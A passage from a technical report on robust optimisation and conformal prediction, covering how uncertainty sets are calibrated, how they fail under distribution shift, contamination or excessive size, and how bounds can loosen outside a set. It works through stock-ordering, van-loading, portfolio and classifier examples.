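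This argument doesn't require a good model. A poor model makes larger errors, so it gets a wider interval with the same coverage. But the owner has to hold out the second group, because a model usually makes smaller errors on the cases used to fit it than on new ones.

With too few held-out cases, the method gives no useful set. It needs at least 19 cases for 95% coverage and 99 cases for 99%. With only nine cases, 95% coverage would require the tenth smallest score, which does not exist, so the set has to include every possible outcome. Guo hit this limit in a test on real share returns. There were 12 calibration periods, but the formula required the thirteenth smallest score, so the conformal radius was infinite.

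The 80% in the example is an average over both the held-out samples the owner might have drawn and future months. If the errors are independent, there is about a 20% chance that an interval based on nine errors will cover less than 70% of future months. The guarantees for scenario optimisation and for sets built from tests treat the randomness in the sample separately from the randomness in future months, and they need more data. An owner who uses the largest past error as s needs nine held-out months for average coverage of 90%, but 29 months to be 95% confident that coverage is at least 90%.

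### Conformal sets in robust optimisation

Robust optimisation can use the interval like any other uncertainty set. Balancing the costs at 90 and 118 gives an order of 112.4, with a cost of at most 22.4 anywhere in the interval. The cost therefore stays within that bound with probability at least 80%. The interval moves with the forecast, so in a month with a forecast of 150 the order rises to 158.4 while the bound stays the same.

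Johnstone and Cox (2021), in *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, extended this to several uncertain quantities at once. Their score is the Mahalanobis distance

√( eᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ e ),

where e is the list of forecast errors and Σ̂ their estimated covariance. An error counts for less if it lies in a direction in which errors are usually large. The outcomes with a score of at most s form an ellipsoid, which robust optimisation already knows how to handle.

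The traditional ellipsoid has the same shape but takes its size from the chi-square distribution. That size is exact for normal errors with a known mean and covariance, and approximate otherwise. For two quantities at 95% coverage it is always √5.99, or about 2.45, while the conformal size grows if the errors have heavier tails. In simulated problems, Johnstone and Cox found that conformal sets were competitive with traditional ones. They also describe full conformal prediction, which adds each candidate outcome to the data in turn and refits the model. This avoids holding cases out but takes much more computation.

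Each past month has one score, however many products the shop sells, so 19 held-out months are enough for a set that covers the demands for all ten products at once with 95% probability. This is far fewer than a Wasserstein ball needs in ten dimensions, but the guarantee applies to next month's demand, not to average costs. The number of products can still affect the size of the set, because covariance is harder to estimate for more products and a poor estimate makes the ellipsoid larger than necessary.

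The same rank argument can calibrate the radius of an ambiguity set, with whole decision problems in place of months. For each past problem, Guo computes the distance between the true distribution and the centre of the ball, and uses the difference between that distance and a predicted radius as the score. A planner normally never learns the true distribution, so the method needs simulated problems whose distributions are known, or a measurable substitute that rarely understates the true distance.

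### Averages and changing conditions

A conformal interval can reach its target coverage on average and still fail on every market day, as in the earlier example. The owner can fix this by calibrating market days separately, but a 95% interval then needs 19 held-out market days. If one day in twenty is a market day, the owner needs about 380 days of records. Separate calibration is practical for a few groups chosen in advance, but not for every combination of weather, season and price.

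The rank argument also fails if the next case differs systematically from the past ones. Guo tested a ball around a distribution of returns predicted from current conditions, with a conformal radius calibrated for 95% containment. The ball contained the truth in 94.7% of problems when conditions resembled those in the calibration data. Containment fell to 91.0% when conditions had unusually low values, 76.2% when they had unusually high ones, and 19.4% when Guo deliberately gave the prediction model the wrong form. A simpler ball that ignored current conditions stayed above 95% in the first three settings and fell to 68.9% in the last. It also had lower average regret.

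This problem is common in data collected over time, since demand this year may not resemble demand three years ago. In a simulated sequence of 1,500 periods with an abrupt change, a fixed conformal radius achieved only 59.3% containment and never recovered. A rule that kept adjusting the radius achieved 94.9% and recovered 123 periods after the change, while a rule that gave more weight to recent errors achieved 94.7% and took 292 periods to recover. Such rules respond only after some misses, so they protect the planner least just after a change.

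### Better containment without better decisions

Guo's August 2026 experiments also show that a planner can gain little from reaching the coverage target. Besides the two methods compared earlier for each study, the full results include two other ways of setting the radius around the predicted distribution. One uses a model's prediction of the radius without conformal correction, and the other applies a single cautious value to every problem.

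| Method | Containment | Average radius | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stock ordering** | | | |
| Centred on past data | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0.68 |
| Predicted centre, uncorrected radius | 95.6% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Predicted centre, conformal radius | 95.5% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Predicted centre, fixed radius | 99.1% | 26.6 | 1.22 |
| **Portfolio choice** | | | |
| Centred on past data | 0% | 0.029 | 0.00329 |
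| Predicted centre, uncorrected radius | 80.9% | 0.130 | 0.00329 |
| Predicted centre, conformal radius | 95.3% | 0.138 | 0.00329 |
| Predicted centre, fixed radius | 100% | 1.119 | 0.00329 |

In the stock-ordering study, the costs were the same as in the shop and demand had no upper limit. Each unit of the radius r therefore adds 4 to the worst expected cost, as in the shop's earlier example. For any order q,

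worst expected cost of q = average cost of q at the centre + 4r.

The last term is the same for every order, so the radius raises the bound without affecting which order is cheapest. With the shop's records as the centre, the best order is 120 for every radius. (When demand could not exceed 120, a large radius did change the order, because probability could not move past that limit.)

The predicted centres led to higher regret because they estimated the best order, the 80% level of demand, less accurately than past data did. The bound with the conformal radius was more reliable, but its 4r term was larger, adding about 40 on average compared with 26 for the ball around past data.

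In the portfolio study the radius can affect the decision, yet regret hardly changed. The investor minimises the average loss plus the average loss in the worst 10% of outcomes. A loss in that worst tenth counts once in the first average and ten times in the second, so the ball adds

11 × r × (largest holding)

to the objective. With the conformal radius and five assets, this penalty is 0.30 if the holdings are equal and 1.51 if all the money is in one asset, measured as a share of the sum invested. Differences between the assets' returns are unlikely to outweigh a gap that large. The investor is therefore pushed towards equal holdings, and a bigger radius cannot push any further. This would explain why the three balls with a predicted centre had exactly the same average regret, even though the largest radius was more than eight times the smallest.

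Guo's test on real returns fits this explanation. For portfolios of 49 US industries between 2007 and 2025, adding a safety margin to the radius raised containment, judged against the returns that followed, from 77% to 94%. The annual return after costs went from 10.39% to 10.38%, and the portfolio was about as volatile as one with equal holdings.

Guo also proves a limit on average regret that shows how a larger radius can help or hurt:

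average regret ≤ 2 × L × (average radius) + B × (probability of a miss),

where L is the Lipschitz constant and B the largest possible regret. Enlarging the ball lowers the second term and raises the first.

### Sets for a planner who wants a reliable minimum

Coverage is the right requirement for one kind of planner, as long as the set is also designed for the decision. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) considers a planner who sees some information about each case, takes an action and wants to promise a minimum result. The promise can differ from case to case, but it has to hold in at least 1−α of cases overall. The planner tries to make the average promise as high as possible. The paper extends the value-at-risk result for a single decision to decisions that depend on the case.

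They proved that such a planner loses nothing by using prediction sets and choosing the action whose worst result over the set is best. The argument is the same as for value at risk, except that each case has its own set, which contains the outcomes in which the best possible action delivers at least the promised minimum. They also showed that if α is below one half and the planner knows only the sets and their average coverage, no other rule has a better guarantee.

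The remaining question is which sets to use. In Kiyani and colleagues' main example, a doctor with a chest X-ray can do nothing, give antibiotics, order quarantine or order more tests. On their scale, doing nothing is worth 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19. Testing is worth 4 for a healthy patient, 8 for one with COVID-19 and 10 for one with lung opacity, a shadow on the X-ray.

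Suppose half of the patients have a 92% chance of being healthy and an 8% chance of COVID-19, and the other half have a 92% chance of lung opacity and an 8% chance of COVID-19. If the doctor wants 95% coverage in each group, both sets have to include COVID-19. The doctor then tests everyone and can promise 4 to the first group and 8 to the second, an average of 6. If the doctor only needs 95% coverage on average, the first group's set can leave out COVID-19. Coverage is then 92% in the first group and 100% in the second, or 96% overall, and the average promise rises to 9.

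The general solution works the same way. Let θ(x,t) be the best result the planner can promise with probability t in case x. The optimal coverage for each case is the t that maximises

θ(x,t) + β × t,

where β is a price for coverage, set so that the average comes to 1−α. Risk-averse calibration, their practical method, estimates θ from a model's probabilities and uses held-out cases to adjust β. If the cases are exchangeable, the promises hold at the required rate even when the model's probabilities are wrong, although a poor model leads to lower promises.

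In a test on real X-rays, a doctor who trusted the model and maximised expected utility would have done nothing for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. Risk-averse calibration with α at 2% reduced this to below 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%. On film recommendations, with α at 5%, it reduced by 75% the share of badly rated films that were recommended, and average utility fell by 15%. The utility it guaranteed was also higher than that guaranteed by worst-case choices over standard conformal sets.

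### Losses outside the set

The two-group example also shows a weakness of the criterion, which limits how often the result falls below the promise but not how far below. The criterion therefore allows the 8% of patients in the healthy-looking group who have COVID-19 to go untreated.

*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* replaces the promised minimum with expected loss. Suppose the planner knows only that the outcome is in the set with a probability of at least 1−α. The worst distribution puts 1−α on the most harmful outcome inside the set and α on the most harmful outcome outside it, if that is worse. The worst expected loss of an action is therefore

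(worst loss inside) + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term is zero if the worst outcome is inside the set. The best action is the one for which this total is lowest.

Suppose a patient's set contains only "healthy", α is 8%, and losses are 10 minus the utility. Doing nothing has a worst loss of 0 inside the set and 10 outside, for a total of 0.8. Testing has a worst loss of 6 inside and less outside, for a total of 6, so doing nothing is better. If the losses from serious mistakes were ten times larger, the total for doing nothing would rise to 8 while testing stayed at 6, so testing would be better. A rule based only on losses inside the set would still choose doing nothing.

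The paper tested both versions on the X-ray data. With the original losses, the new method made fewer critical mistakes than risk-averse calibration but had a slightly higher average loss. With the tenfold losses, risk-averse calibration got much worse as α increased, while the new method stayed stable and almost eliminated critical mistakes. Its average loss was close to that of a doctor who trusts the model.

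The theory behind the new rule assumes coverage of 1−α in every case, while the conformal procedure guarantees it only on average. If the misses are concentrated among the patients a mistake would harm most, the average loss can exceed the calculated worst case. The planner must also know the largest possible loss outside the set.

When the action changes the outcome, as a treatment or a discount does, the planner needs a separate set for each action. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, point out that 95% coverage for each set does not guarantee 95% coverage for the action chosen. Suppose a shop can send either of two marketing emails. A set that wrongly leaves out bad outcomes makes its email look attractive, so the worst-case rule tends to pick it. If each set misses 5% of the time, on different occasions, and the rule always picks the email whose set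 missed, the outcome falls outside the chosen set 10% of the time.

Zheng and Jin instead require coverage of the outcome that results from the action chosen using the sets. They prove that, under this requirement, the worst-case rule is optimal for a planner who wants the highest promised minimum utility, and they develop a conformal procedure that meets the requirement in finite samples. In simulations and an experiment with real email-marketing data, the procedure gave higher utility than existing methods.

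### Setting the size by its consequences

A planner can also keep the shape of a set and choose its size according to how the decisions turn out. Suppose the owner of the van has reweighed 99 past loads of 100 crates, each label is wrong by exactly 1 kg, and the errors are independent. A conformal ball that contains the list of label errors must have a radius of 10, which means a slack of 100 kg, as much as the box requires. If the owner instead uses the total error as the score, the slack for 99% reliability is the largest total among the 99 loads, typically about 25 kg. The 99% reliability does not depend on the errors within a load being independent, because if a faulty scale had shifted all the labels together in some of the loads, those loads' totals would include the shift.

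The van is a simple case because the total error does not depend on how much slack the owner leaves. Usually a larger set leads to a different decision, which can fail in new ways. Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations*, address this problem when scheduling electricity generation and reserves 15 minutes ahead. Wind power is uncertain, and the schedule must stay within the limits on reserves and transmission lines with a chosen probability.

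A forecasting model determines the centre and shape of the set. To choose the size, they solve the scheduling problem for every held-out case at each of 40 sizes, and record whether the actual wind would have broken a limit. A schedule based on a larger set can break a limit that the schedule from a smaller set respected. If this happens for some case, they also count that case as a violation at every smaller size. They then take the smallest size for which

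(number of violations + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the permitted probability of a violation. With 1,500 held-out cases and ε at 5%, this allows up to 74 violations.

If the cases are exchangeable and the largest size never leads to a violation, the chance of a violation in the next case is at most ε, averaged over the held-out data. In a small test network, ordinary conformal sets exceeded the reliability target by an average of 8.5 percentage points. Stratigakos and colleagues reduced this excess to 4.0 points and also lowered operating costs. Changing how the size was calibrated mattered more than changing the shape. The main practical burden is computation, since testing 40 sizes on 1,500 cases means solving up to 60,000 scheduling problems. In a larger network, some big sets had no feasible schedule, so the researchers had to relax the constraints, which can invalidate the guarantee.

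All these methods start from a target such as 95%. Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, instead estimate what each size would deliver and let the planner choose. For every size, they calculate two averages over n held-out cases. One is the share of outcomes outside the set, and the other is the regret compared with the best decision in hindsight. They adjust each average to

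(n × average + B) / (n + 1),

where B is the largest value the quantity can take. This amounts to assuming that the next case will be as bad as possible. If one of 19 outcomes falls outside the set, the estimated miss rate is (1 + 1)/20, or 10%.

The estimates are at least as high as the true values on average over samples, but a particular estimate can still be too low. Picking a size because its estimates look good makes this more likely. Zhou and Zhu therefore split the held-out cases, use one half to choose the size, and recalculate its estimates on the other half. In tests on linear programming, stock ordering, portfolios and shortest paths, this method chose sizes close to the best for a given preference between misses and regret. Three standard rules that aimed for a 5% miss rate had few misses but high regret. The guarantee requires knowing B, but in some cases Zhou and Zhu used the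 largest loss in the data instead.

Increasing coverage can also reduce regret. Suppose the shop's owner uses the interval from 100 − s to 100 + s, so that the robust order is 100 + 0.6s. With the recorded demands, the average cost is 25 when s is 0, 22 when s is 20, and 20 when s is about 33. Up to that point, a larger set improves both coverage and cost, because being short is so expensive that the nominal order was too low. Beyond that point, the cost rises again, to 24 when s is 40. In Zhou and Zhu's stock-ordering and portfolio tests, some set sizes were also worse than others on both counts.

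A planner may also care how much the expected cost would change if the model were slightly wrong. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021) choose the uncertainty set's size by weighing mean cost against this sensitivity. For a small divergence ball, the sensitivity depends on how much the cost varies between outcomes, since reweighting outcomes has no effect if they all cost the same. Guo lists their work among the more adaptive alternatives to concentration radii.

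In the shop, an order of 120 has the lowest average cost, 20, with a standard deviation of 14.1. An order of 116 raises the average cost by 5%, to 21, but reduces the standard deviation by almost 40%, to 8.7. When costs change smoothly with the decision, a small first step away from the nominal solution barely raises the average cost, which is flat at its minimum, but may already reduce the standard deviation.

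Plotting the two figures for a range of radii gives a mean–sensitivity frontier, and the owner can pick a point on it. With 40 months of records, the radius that gave 95% coverage was 0.15, which leads to an order of about 116. With 4,000 months, the radius for 95% coverage would be only 0.0015, and the order would go back to 120. The owner might still prefer 116 if demand could change in future. The frontier shows how much that choice worsens the average result, but it provides no coverage guarantee and does not determine how much sensitivity the owner should accept.

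## How misspecified sets fail

An owner who orders stock by rule of thumb may unknowingly have spare protection. Optimisation removes it, because giving up any margin that the set does not require can lower the worst-case cost. In the stock example, both ends of the interval from 80 to 120 bind, because moving the order of 112 either way would raise the cost at one of them. The cost at either end equals the bound of 32, so the bound fails as soon as demand leaves the interval. Demand of 121 costs 36, and demand of 79 costs 33. Similarly, an owner who allows 30 kg of slack loads the van to 1,970 kg by the labels, so the van is overweight as soon as the errors total more than 30 kg.

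### Errors in a random direction

When the true parameters fall slightly outside the uncertainty set, the harm may be small. It depends on how steeply the loss rises there and on whether the error hurts the chosen decision.

Gancarova and Todd (2011), in *A Robust Robust Optimization Result*, calculated the average damage when a planner maximises the wrong linear objective and takes no precautions. Let w be the true list of coefficients, v the list the planner uses, and α the angle between them. The loss is the best achievable true value minus the true value of the planner's decision. The range is the gap between the best and worst achievable true values. For any closed and bounded set of allowed decisions,

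expected loss / expected range = (1 − cos α) / 2.

An angle of 10 degrees causes a loss of 0.8% of the range, and an angle of 30 degrees causes a loss of 6.7%. When the angle is small, halving it reduces the loss to about a quarter.

The proof assumes that w points in a random direction and that v is w turned by α, again in a random direction. v and w are then interchangeable, so we can treat the true objective as cos α times v plus a random error at right angles to v. The planner's decision depends only on v, and the error is as likely to help the decision as to harm it, so it averages out. On average, the decision achieves cos α times the best possible value and loses the remaining 1 − cos α. On average, the range is twice the best value, because w and −w are equally likely.

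The formula divides one average by another, which is not the same as averaging the ratio. Gancarova and Todd's simulations of two NETLIB problems suggested that the formula is also a good guide to the average ratio.

The worst-case loss can be far larger than the average loss. If the allowed decisions form a line segment perpendicular to v, the planner sees no difference between them and may pick the worst, which loses the entire range. Even if the set of allowed decisions contains a ball of radius 0.5 and lies within a ball of radius 1, an angle of 5.7 degrees can cause a loss of 16% of the range, while the average loss at that angle is 0.25%.

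The result is reassuring about small, haphazard errors in an objective. It does not cover errors in constraints, such as the tiny ones that made the PILOT4 solution unusable. Real errors also often have a pattern, as when one faulty scale affects every label. The rest of this section is about such errors.

### The wrong kind of change

Suppose again that demand is 130 on market days, which are 5% of all days, and 100 on other days. The owner worries that market days will become more common, so she builds an ambiguity set that allows their share to rise to 20%. If demand on market days rises to 160, the set offers no protection, because it allows the mix of days to change but not the demand on each kind of day.

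Machine learning researchers distinguish these two changes when a model predicts an outcome Y from inputs X. In an X-shift, the mix of inputs changes, while in a Y|X-shift, the same inputs lead to different outcomes. In *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied which kind occurs in practice and whether robust methods help. They trained models on one population and tested them on another, such as predicting whether people in Puerto Rico earn more than $50,000 with a model trained on Californians. The August 2025 revision covers 172 pairs of populations from 8 datasets, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations (each a method with one choice of settings). Y|X-shifts were more common than X-shifts, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones.

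To separate changes in the mix of inputs from changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, they used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023). The method first trains a classifier to predict which population a person comes from. It then gives the most weight to people whose population the classifier cannot predict, since their inputs are common in both populations. If the model makes more errors on these people in the new population than in the old one, the relationship between inputs and outcomes must have changed. The method attributes the rest of the drop in performance to the mix of inputs.

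*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, the 2023 conference version of the study, analysed 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In at least 80% of them, the fall was mainly due to Y|X-shifts. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing inputs are often the cause. Accuracy fell by 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico, but by only 2.1 points when they added each person's English proficiency to the inputs. The same addition made no significant difference between California and South Dakota, so a model's owner needs to know which shift to expect before choosing a remedy.

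The distributionally robust methods were also sensitive to their settings. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the methods perturb the training distribution within a set chosen in advance, with no information about the target population. Using a small amount of target data to choose the settings notably improved the results.

They also found that the type of model and the method of choosing its settings affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius did. Namkoong's slides, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, describe an analysis of about 10,000 robust models. The type of model (tree ensemble, linear model or neural network) mattered most, and the effect of the ambiguity set varied by prediction task. The worst-case distribution for a model trained on California data did not resemble any of the real target states.

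The choice of set still matters. Namkoong reports that performance varied a lot with which variables the set allowed to shift, and the sets in the study were mostly standard ones that nobody had designed for the changes in question. The study measured accuracy and did not check whether robust bounds held. In the conference version, the robust methods mostly used neural networks while many rivals used tree ensembles, so a difference between them is harder to attribute to robustness. The data in that version were tables about people and traffic. Y|X-shifts are less likely in images and text, where the input usually contains most of the information needed to predict the outcome.

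The findings count against the common practice of putting a convenient ball around the data, tuning its radius and expecting protection against whatever happens next.

### A worst case that does not change the decision

An uncertainty set can contain the true distribution and give a valid bound, yet have no effect on the decision. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved that this happens in classification when the set is a divergence ball and the loss is the classifier's error rate.

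A divergence ball reweights the recorded cases. Every mistake costs 1 and every correct answer costs 0, so the worst distribution simply gives more weight to the mistakes. It makes no difference which cases the classifier gets wrong. For the divergence with φ(x) = (x−1)² and a radius of δ, a classifier with an error rate of e on the training data has a worst-case error rate of

e + √(δ × e × (1−e)),

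up to a maximum of 1. This figure rises with e, so the classifier with the lowest training error also has the lowest worst-case error.

For example, suppose classifier A gets half the cases wrong in a group that makes up 20% of the data and none wrong elsewhere, so its error rate is 10%. Classifier B gets 12% wrong in every group. With an uncertainty ball of radius 0.5, the worst-case error rates are 31% for A and 35% for B, so the planner chooses A. If the small group then grows to 40% of cases, A's error rate doubles to 20% while B's stays at 12%. The ball contains the new distribution and both bounds hold, but the planner has the worse classifier.

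In practice, programmers train classifiers with a smoother loss because the error rate is hard to minimise directly. Hu and colleagues show that this does not avoid the problem. If the training distribution is fully known and the classifier can take any form, robust training with the usual smooth losses has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. With limited data and a yes-or-no outcome, any solution that robust training settles on is one that ordinary training could also settle on with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. Hu and colleagues conclude that the steeper loss does more harm than good in classification because it makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers.

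This result occurs because all mistakes carry the same loss and the ball allows any individual case to gain or lose weight. In regression, where the loss depends on the size of the error, the same training can provide real protection, though it can be extremely sensitive to outliers. For classification, Hu and colleagues propose restricting the set with assumptions about the structure of the change. If the ball above could change only the sizes of the two groups, the small group could grow to at most 48% of cases. The worst-case error would then be 24% for A and 12% for B, and the planner would choose B.

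The theorem may explain some of the poor results that Liu and colleagues found, since they judged classifiers by accuracy and some of their methods used divergence balls.

### Contaminated data

Outliers can spoil a set by moving its centre. Suppose someone enters one of the shop's 40 demands as 1,200 instead of 120. The recorded mean rises from 100 to 127, and the standard deviation from 14 to 172. If the owner guards against every distribution with the recorded mean and variance, the order rises from about 111 to 256 and the bound from 28 to 345. Real demand never exceeds 120, so an order of 256 costs 156 on average.

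The divergence ball does better in one respect. With a radius of 0.15, the robust order is 120, and the ball still contains the true distribution. But the worst distribution in the ball raises the weight of the typing error from 2.5% to about 8.5%, because that record is by far the most expensive. The resulting bound on the expected cost is valid, but at 388, compared with 25.5 for the correct records, it is too loose to be useful.

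A planner who suspects such errors can use the set of all distributions obtained by removing up to a share ε of the recorded data. If the bad records make up no more than that share, the set contains the clean distribution, but it also contains distributions that keep the bad records and drop good ones. The worst-case distribution drops the lowest-cost records and keeps the typing error, so the bound remains high.

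Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, address contamination that appears after the planner has built the set. The past data are clean, but a share ε of future cases may come from any distribution at all. This is a classical model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. The worst expected cost is

(1−ε) × (average cost) + ε × (highest possible cost).

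If demand has no upper limit, the highest possible cost is infinite for every order, however small ε is. All orders then look equally bad, so the planner has no basis for choosing among them.

Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the contamination to a bounded region, the bulk, that contains most of the training distribution. They use one part of the data to choose the shape of the region, such as an ellipsoid, and another part to choose its size. With m cases in the second part, they take the smallest region whose recorded share of cases is at least

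1 − γ + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ).

With probability at least 1−δ, the region then contains at least a share 1−γ of the true distribution. The square root allows for sampling error and can be large. With 40 cases and 95% confidence, it is 0.21, so the planner cannot certify that any region contains more than 79% of the distribution. With 1,000 cases, the limit is 96%.

Suppose the bulk in the shop example is the interval from 80 to 120. The planner minimises 1−ε times the average cost plus ε times the highest cost in the interval. When ε is below 20%, the best order is 120, the same as with the correct records. Above 20%, it is 112, which is the order that robust optimisation gives for the whole interval.

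Outcomes outside the bulk need a separate allowance, which depends on how heavy the cost's tails are. The full bound also depends on how much contamination there will be and where it will fall. The planner cannot learn either from clean training data, so Chen and colleagues choose ε by testing several values on held-out data.

They compared the method with others in three settings.

- **Stock ordering.** For five products with heavy-tailed demand, they added sudden spikes to 10% or 20% of the test cases. The new method gave the best trade-off between average cost and variability. Without spikes, it was too cautious at large values of ε, but its best result was similar to the best of its rivals.
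- **House prices.** They trained models on the eastern half of a Californian dataset and tested them on the western fifth. The average error was 13% lower than with a Wasserstein method, and the largest errors were about 10% lower.
- **Online comments.** In the worst of 16 groups, accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 45.6% for a method that protects against changes in group sizes and 2.2% for ordinary training. Average accuracy was 82.8%, 77.0% and 89.1% respectively.

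The gains are consistent, but 51.6% accuracy is barely better than chance when there are only two possible answers. The experiments used simple word features to keep the comparison controlled. The house-price test used a change of region rather than random contamination, so the set can help even when its model of the change is only roughly right.

### Protection in one direction

Protecting a system against expected hazards can make it more vulnerable to others. Carlson and Doyle studied this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with a model of a forest on a 32 by 32 grid. Each cell holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell and burns every tree connected to it. The designer knows where sparks are likely to land and arranges the trees so that as many as possible survive on average.

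The best designs are dense forests divided by firebreaks, with average yields above 90% of the grid. Firebreaks take up space, so the designer puts most of them where sparks are common and leaves large unbroken patches where sparks are rare. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derived the best size for each patch in a continuous version of the model. In two dimensions, this size is proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the local density of sparks, so patches are 100 times larger where sparks are 1,000 times rarer. This is sensible as long as the estimate of p is right. If sparks start to land in the large patches, each one burns 100 times as much forest as a spark in a small patch.

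Carlson and Doyle found that these designs were also extremely sensitive to small flaws. One tree in the wrong place can bridge a firebreak and let a fire through. A random forest has a much lower yield, but moving a few trees hardly changes how it burns, and its average losses do not depend on where the sparks land.

The designer in this model maximises an average under one distribution, so the design is what this report calls a nominal solution. A robust design has the same weakness if its uncertainty set allows for sparks in only some places, because the designer then has no reason to use space for firebreaks anywhere else. Carlson and Doyle stress that the model does not describe real forests, but they see the same combination of strength and fragility in power grids, computer networks and living things.

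Protection against large losses can require only a small reduction in average yield. Newman and colleagues gave the designer an aversion to large losses, which led to smaller patches in the quiet areas. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, this reduced the average yield from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate aversion and 0.888 with strong aversion, and eliminated fires that destroy the whole forest. They conjecture, but did not test, that such designs also cope better with gaps in firebreaks and changes in the sparks. They note that the loss in average performance could be larger in other models.

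An attacker can make an image classifier fail with changes to an image that people cannot see. The usual defence, adversarial training, is a form of robust optimisation. For each training image, the programmer searches an uncertainty set of slightly altered images for the one that causes the largest error, and trains the classifier on it. To define the set, the programmer needs a measure of how much an image has changed. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value in the image, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

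*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trained classifiers against L∞ changes of up to 4/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and tested them against L1 changes of up to 75, L2 changes of up to 2, and common problems such as blur and snow. The three norm-based sets overlap but have very different shapes. Changing one value from 0 to 1 has a size of 1 under all three norms, which is within the L1 and L2 limits but about 64 times the L∞ limit, so training never includes such a change. Across 1,440 training configurations and six datasets, performance varied considerably with the type of network and its pretraining. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best. As in the study of census data, choices unrelated to the uncertainty set strongly affected how well protection carried over to new threats.

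The size of the changes matters as well as their type. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) found that classifiers trained for one size of change got substantially worse when the attack used another. A single network trained on a range of sizes did better in every comparison, even though the researchers gave it the wrong size at test time. Some of the fragility therefore comes from training for a single size, and training for several can reduce it.

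### Sets that are too large

Enlarging the set to avoid these failures can make the bound meaningless. In the classification example, a radius of 9 allows a distribution made up entirely of mistakes for any classifier with a training error of 10% or more. The worst-case error is then 100%, an upper limit that holds for any classifier without calculation. A classifier that is wrong 10% of the time gets the same score as one that is wrong 40% of the time, so the planner cannot use the bound to choose between them. The infinite worst case in Huber's model has the same effect.

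Large sets can also lead to inaction. Suppose the shop's owner can open a market stall that earns 50 on a dry day and loses 100 on a wet one. If the chance of rain is p, the expected profit is 50 − 150p. An owner who allows for any p up to 0.2 can count on an expected profit of at least 20, and opens the stall. An owner who allows for any p up to 0.5 could have an expected loss of as much as 25, and stays at home. If the true chance is 0.1, staying at home gives up an expected 35 a day. The larger set contains the true chance and its bound is valid, but the owner would have been better off with the smaller one. The investor who left all the money in the bank did so for the same reason.

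Doing nothing is the robust choice only when its result is certain or nearly so. In the stock problem, running out is expensive, so a larger set leads to a larger order. If the owner decides that demand could be anything from 0 to 1,000, the robust order is 800 and the bound is 800. In an ordinary month with demand of 100, the shop has 700 units left over. An observer might call this order reckless, although it results from extreme caution about demand.

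Even a set that improves the worst result can be too large for most purposes. Namkoong describes an experiment in which researchers trained tree ensembles on the worst-case distribution from a Kullback–Leibler ball. The lowest accuracy across 50 target states improved, but overall accuracy fell a lot. This might be a good tradeoff for a regulator who must serve every state, but few businesses would accept it.

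When a set is too small, a cost eventually exceeds the bound and exposes the problem. The owner who orders 800 units has a set that is too large, so the cost stays within the bound every month. To notice the problem, the owner has to compare that cost with what a different order would have cost.

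## Deciding when the truth may lie outside the set

An uncertainty set has a sharp boundary. With an interval from 80 to 120, the shop's owner plans for demand of 120 as carefully as for demand of 100, but does not plan for 121 at all. Instead of widening the set, several methods give a guarantee that covers every possible truth but gradually loosens the further the truth lies from what the planner expected.

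### Bounds that loosen with distance

*Extending Scope of Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski, 2006) gives the example of a communication network. Building it to carry the traffic of an exceptional event as quickly as everyday traffic would cost too much, but losing much of the exceptional traffic would also be bad. A sensible network has short delays for typical traffic and longer, but still limited, delays for anything larger.

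They therefore treat the uncertainty set U as the normal range of the data, and not as everything worth guarding against. The planner looks for the decision x with the smallest σ for which

cost(x, u) ≤ σ + α × dist(u, U) for every possible u,

where dist(u, U) is the distance from u to the nearest point of U. Similarly, a decision may break a constraint by at most α × dist(u, U). Inside U the distance is zero, so the usual robust guarantee applies there. The number α, called the global sensitivity, limits how fast results can get worse outside. A very large α gives back the ordinary robust problem, and an α of zero extends full protection to every possible value.

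Suppose the shop's demand is normally between 80 and 120 but could reach 200 in an exceptional month. The table shows the best order for three values of α.

| α | Order | Highest cost in the normal range | Cost if demand is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 112 | 32 | 352 |
| 2 | 144 | 64 | 224 |
| 0 | 176 | 96 | 96 |

With α at 2, the owner pays up to 64 instead of 32 in a normal month, but saves 128 in the exceptional one. If demand had no upper limit, no order could have a sensitivity below 4, because each extra unit of demand would leave the shop one more unit short.

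For constraints that are linear in the uncertain data, Ben-Tal and colleagues show that when the data can move in any direction, the new requirement splits into two parts. The decision must satisfy the constraint throughout U, and the constraint must not worsen faster than α in any direction. The van from the earlier example satisfies the first part with a slack of 30.3 kg and a ball of radius 3.03. If a faulty scale makes every label 1 kg too low, the list of errors has length 10, so it lies 6.97 outside the ball, and the van is overloaded by 69.7 kg. The sensitivity, which is the overload divided by the distance outside the ball, is therefore 10, the square root of the number of crates. Extra slack would let the van tolerate larger errors before it was overloaded, but would not reduce the sensitivity. Loading 25 heavier crates instead of 100 would halve the sensitivity.

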